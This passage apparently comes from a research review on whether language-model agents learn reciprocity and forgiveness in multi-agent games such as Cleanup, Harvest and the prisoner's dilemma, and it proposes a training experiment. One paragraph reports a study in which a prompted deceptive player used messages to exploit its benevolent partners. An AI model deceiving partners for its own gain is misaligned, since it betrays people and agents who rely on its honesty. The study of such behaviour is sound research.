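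*Pedagogical Games* reports that training with moral rewards on repeated public-goods games reduced harmful actions in unrelated environments by up to 35%. This result is evidence that some effects of training transfer, but it does not measure forgiveness.

### Language models in Cleanup and Harvest

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained four small language models on seven-player versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Without this training, Qwen3-4B fired the cleaning beam in 96% of its moves in Cleanup, often into open sand, and the group collected no apples. The model attempted to clean but failed, so low cooperation in such a game can come from incompetence.

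The researchers let the models choose from longer actions, such as "clean dirt" or "eat apple", and trained a separate set of added parameters for each agent. The Qwen3-4B groups then collected about 93 apples per episode in Cleanup, with some agents cleaning and others eating. In Harvest, training made patches last longer, but the reward barely rose.

However, every agent received the whole team's reward, so no agent gained by free-riding and there was no selfish defector to punish. The experiment shows that language models can learn to divide work and hold back, but it does not test reciprocity.

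The agents in *OpenSocialJax* (2026) could in principle keep punishing each other for past behavior, because they can freeze each other for 12 steps and write lessons for themselves between trials. But they are prompted language models, so rewards do not change their parameters. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write programs that play Cleanup and another gridworld game. Researchers could check these programs for a rule that ends punishment, which they cannot do with a neural network's parameters.

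Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested prompted models in a simpler four-player game where each player chooses to harvest or clean. When the players could exchange messages, one deceptive player earned 7.13 points a round, while its three benevolent partners earned 1.38 each. Without messages, the deceptive player earned 3.76 and its partners 2.14 each. Messages had helped honest pairs recover from mistakes, but in this game they helped a free-rider that the others could not exclude from the benefits of cleaning.

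### Recalled or learned forgiveness

A Q-learning agent starts without any knowledge of tit-for-tat, so if it learns to forgive, that behavior must come from the rewards and its initial estimates. A language model has probably read many descriptions of tit-for-tat and grim trigger. If it forgives after training, it may have learned a new response from the rewards or become more likely to use a strategy it already knew.

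*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) shows how strongly recall can affect play. Ong swapped the payoffs of the two moves, so the move called "defect" became the cooperative one. The table shows how often two older models chose that move in the first round. The ranges cover prompts with and without a request to reason first.

| Prompt with swapped payoffs | GPT-4o | Mistral-Nemo |
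|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% |
| Omits the name but keeps "cooperate" and "defect" | 35–70% | 0–15% |
| Calls the moves X and Y | 70–100% | 75–90% |

When the prompt named the game, both models always chose the move called "cooperate", and their reasoning cited tit-for-tat. They were responding to a familiar description rather than to the payoffs. Neutral labels largely removed this effect. Ong tested only the models' opening moves, not how they responded to a defection.

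A model can still recall a general idea when a game is disguised. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout proposed tit-for-tat in its reasoning in round 121 of the Traveler's Dilemma, a different game in which a player gains by slightly undercutting the other's claim.

Piche and colleagues' results suggest that training taught the agents something beyond recalling a known strategy. An untrained model told to follow tit-for-tat exactly did so in the prisoner's dilemma. It did not achieve robust cooperation in the two less familiar games, while the trained agents usually did. Training may have taught them reciprocity, or only how to apply a known strategy in a new setting.

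Researchers could start to separate these explanations by running the same forced-deviation test before and after training, with neutral labels and a payoff table that sometimes swaps the moves. If the untrained model already punished once and then forgave, the rewards could not explain that response. But even if the response appeared only after training, the model might still have recalled it.

A stronger control would reward an unfamiliar length of punishment. Two copies of the same model could train in the same disguised game with partners that occasionally defect. One copy's partners would resume cooperating only after the model had defected for two rounds in a row, and the other's only after four. The partners would start defecting again if the model took too long to resume cooperating, so that exploiting them would not increase its total reward.

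After training, both copies would face a partner that defects for six rounds, and researchers would record when each first tried to cooperate. If one copy tried after two rounds of punishment and the other after four, the difference must have come from training, because both began with the same knowledge. If both repeated the partner's last move, they would probably be using tit-for-tat from memory even though their rewards favoured a different strategy.
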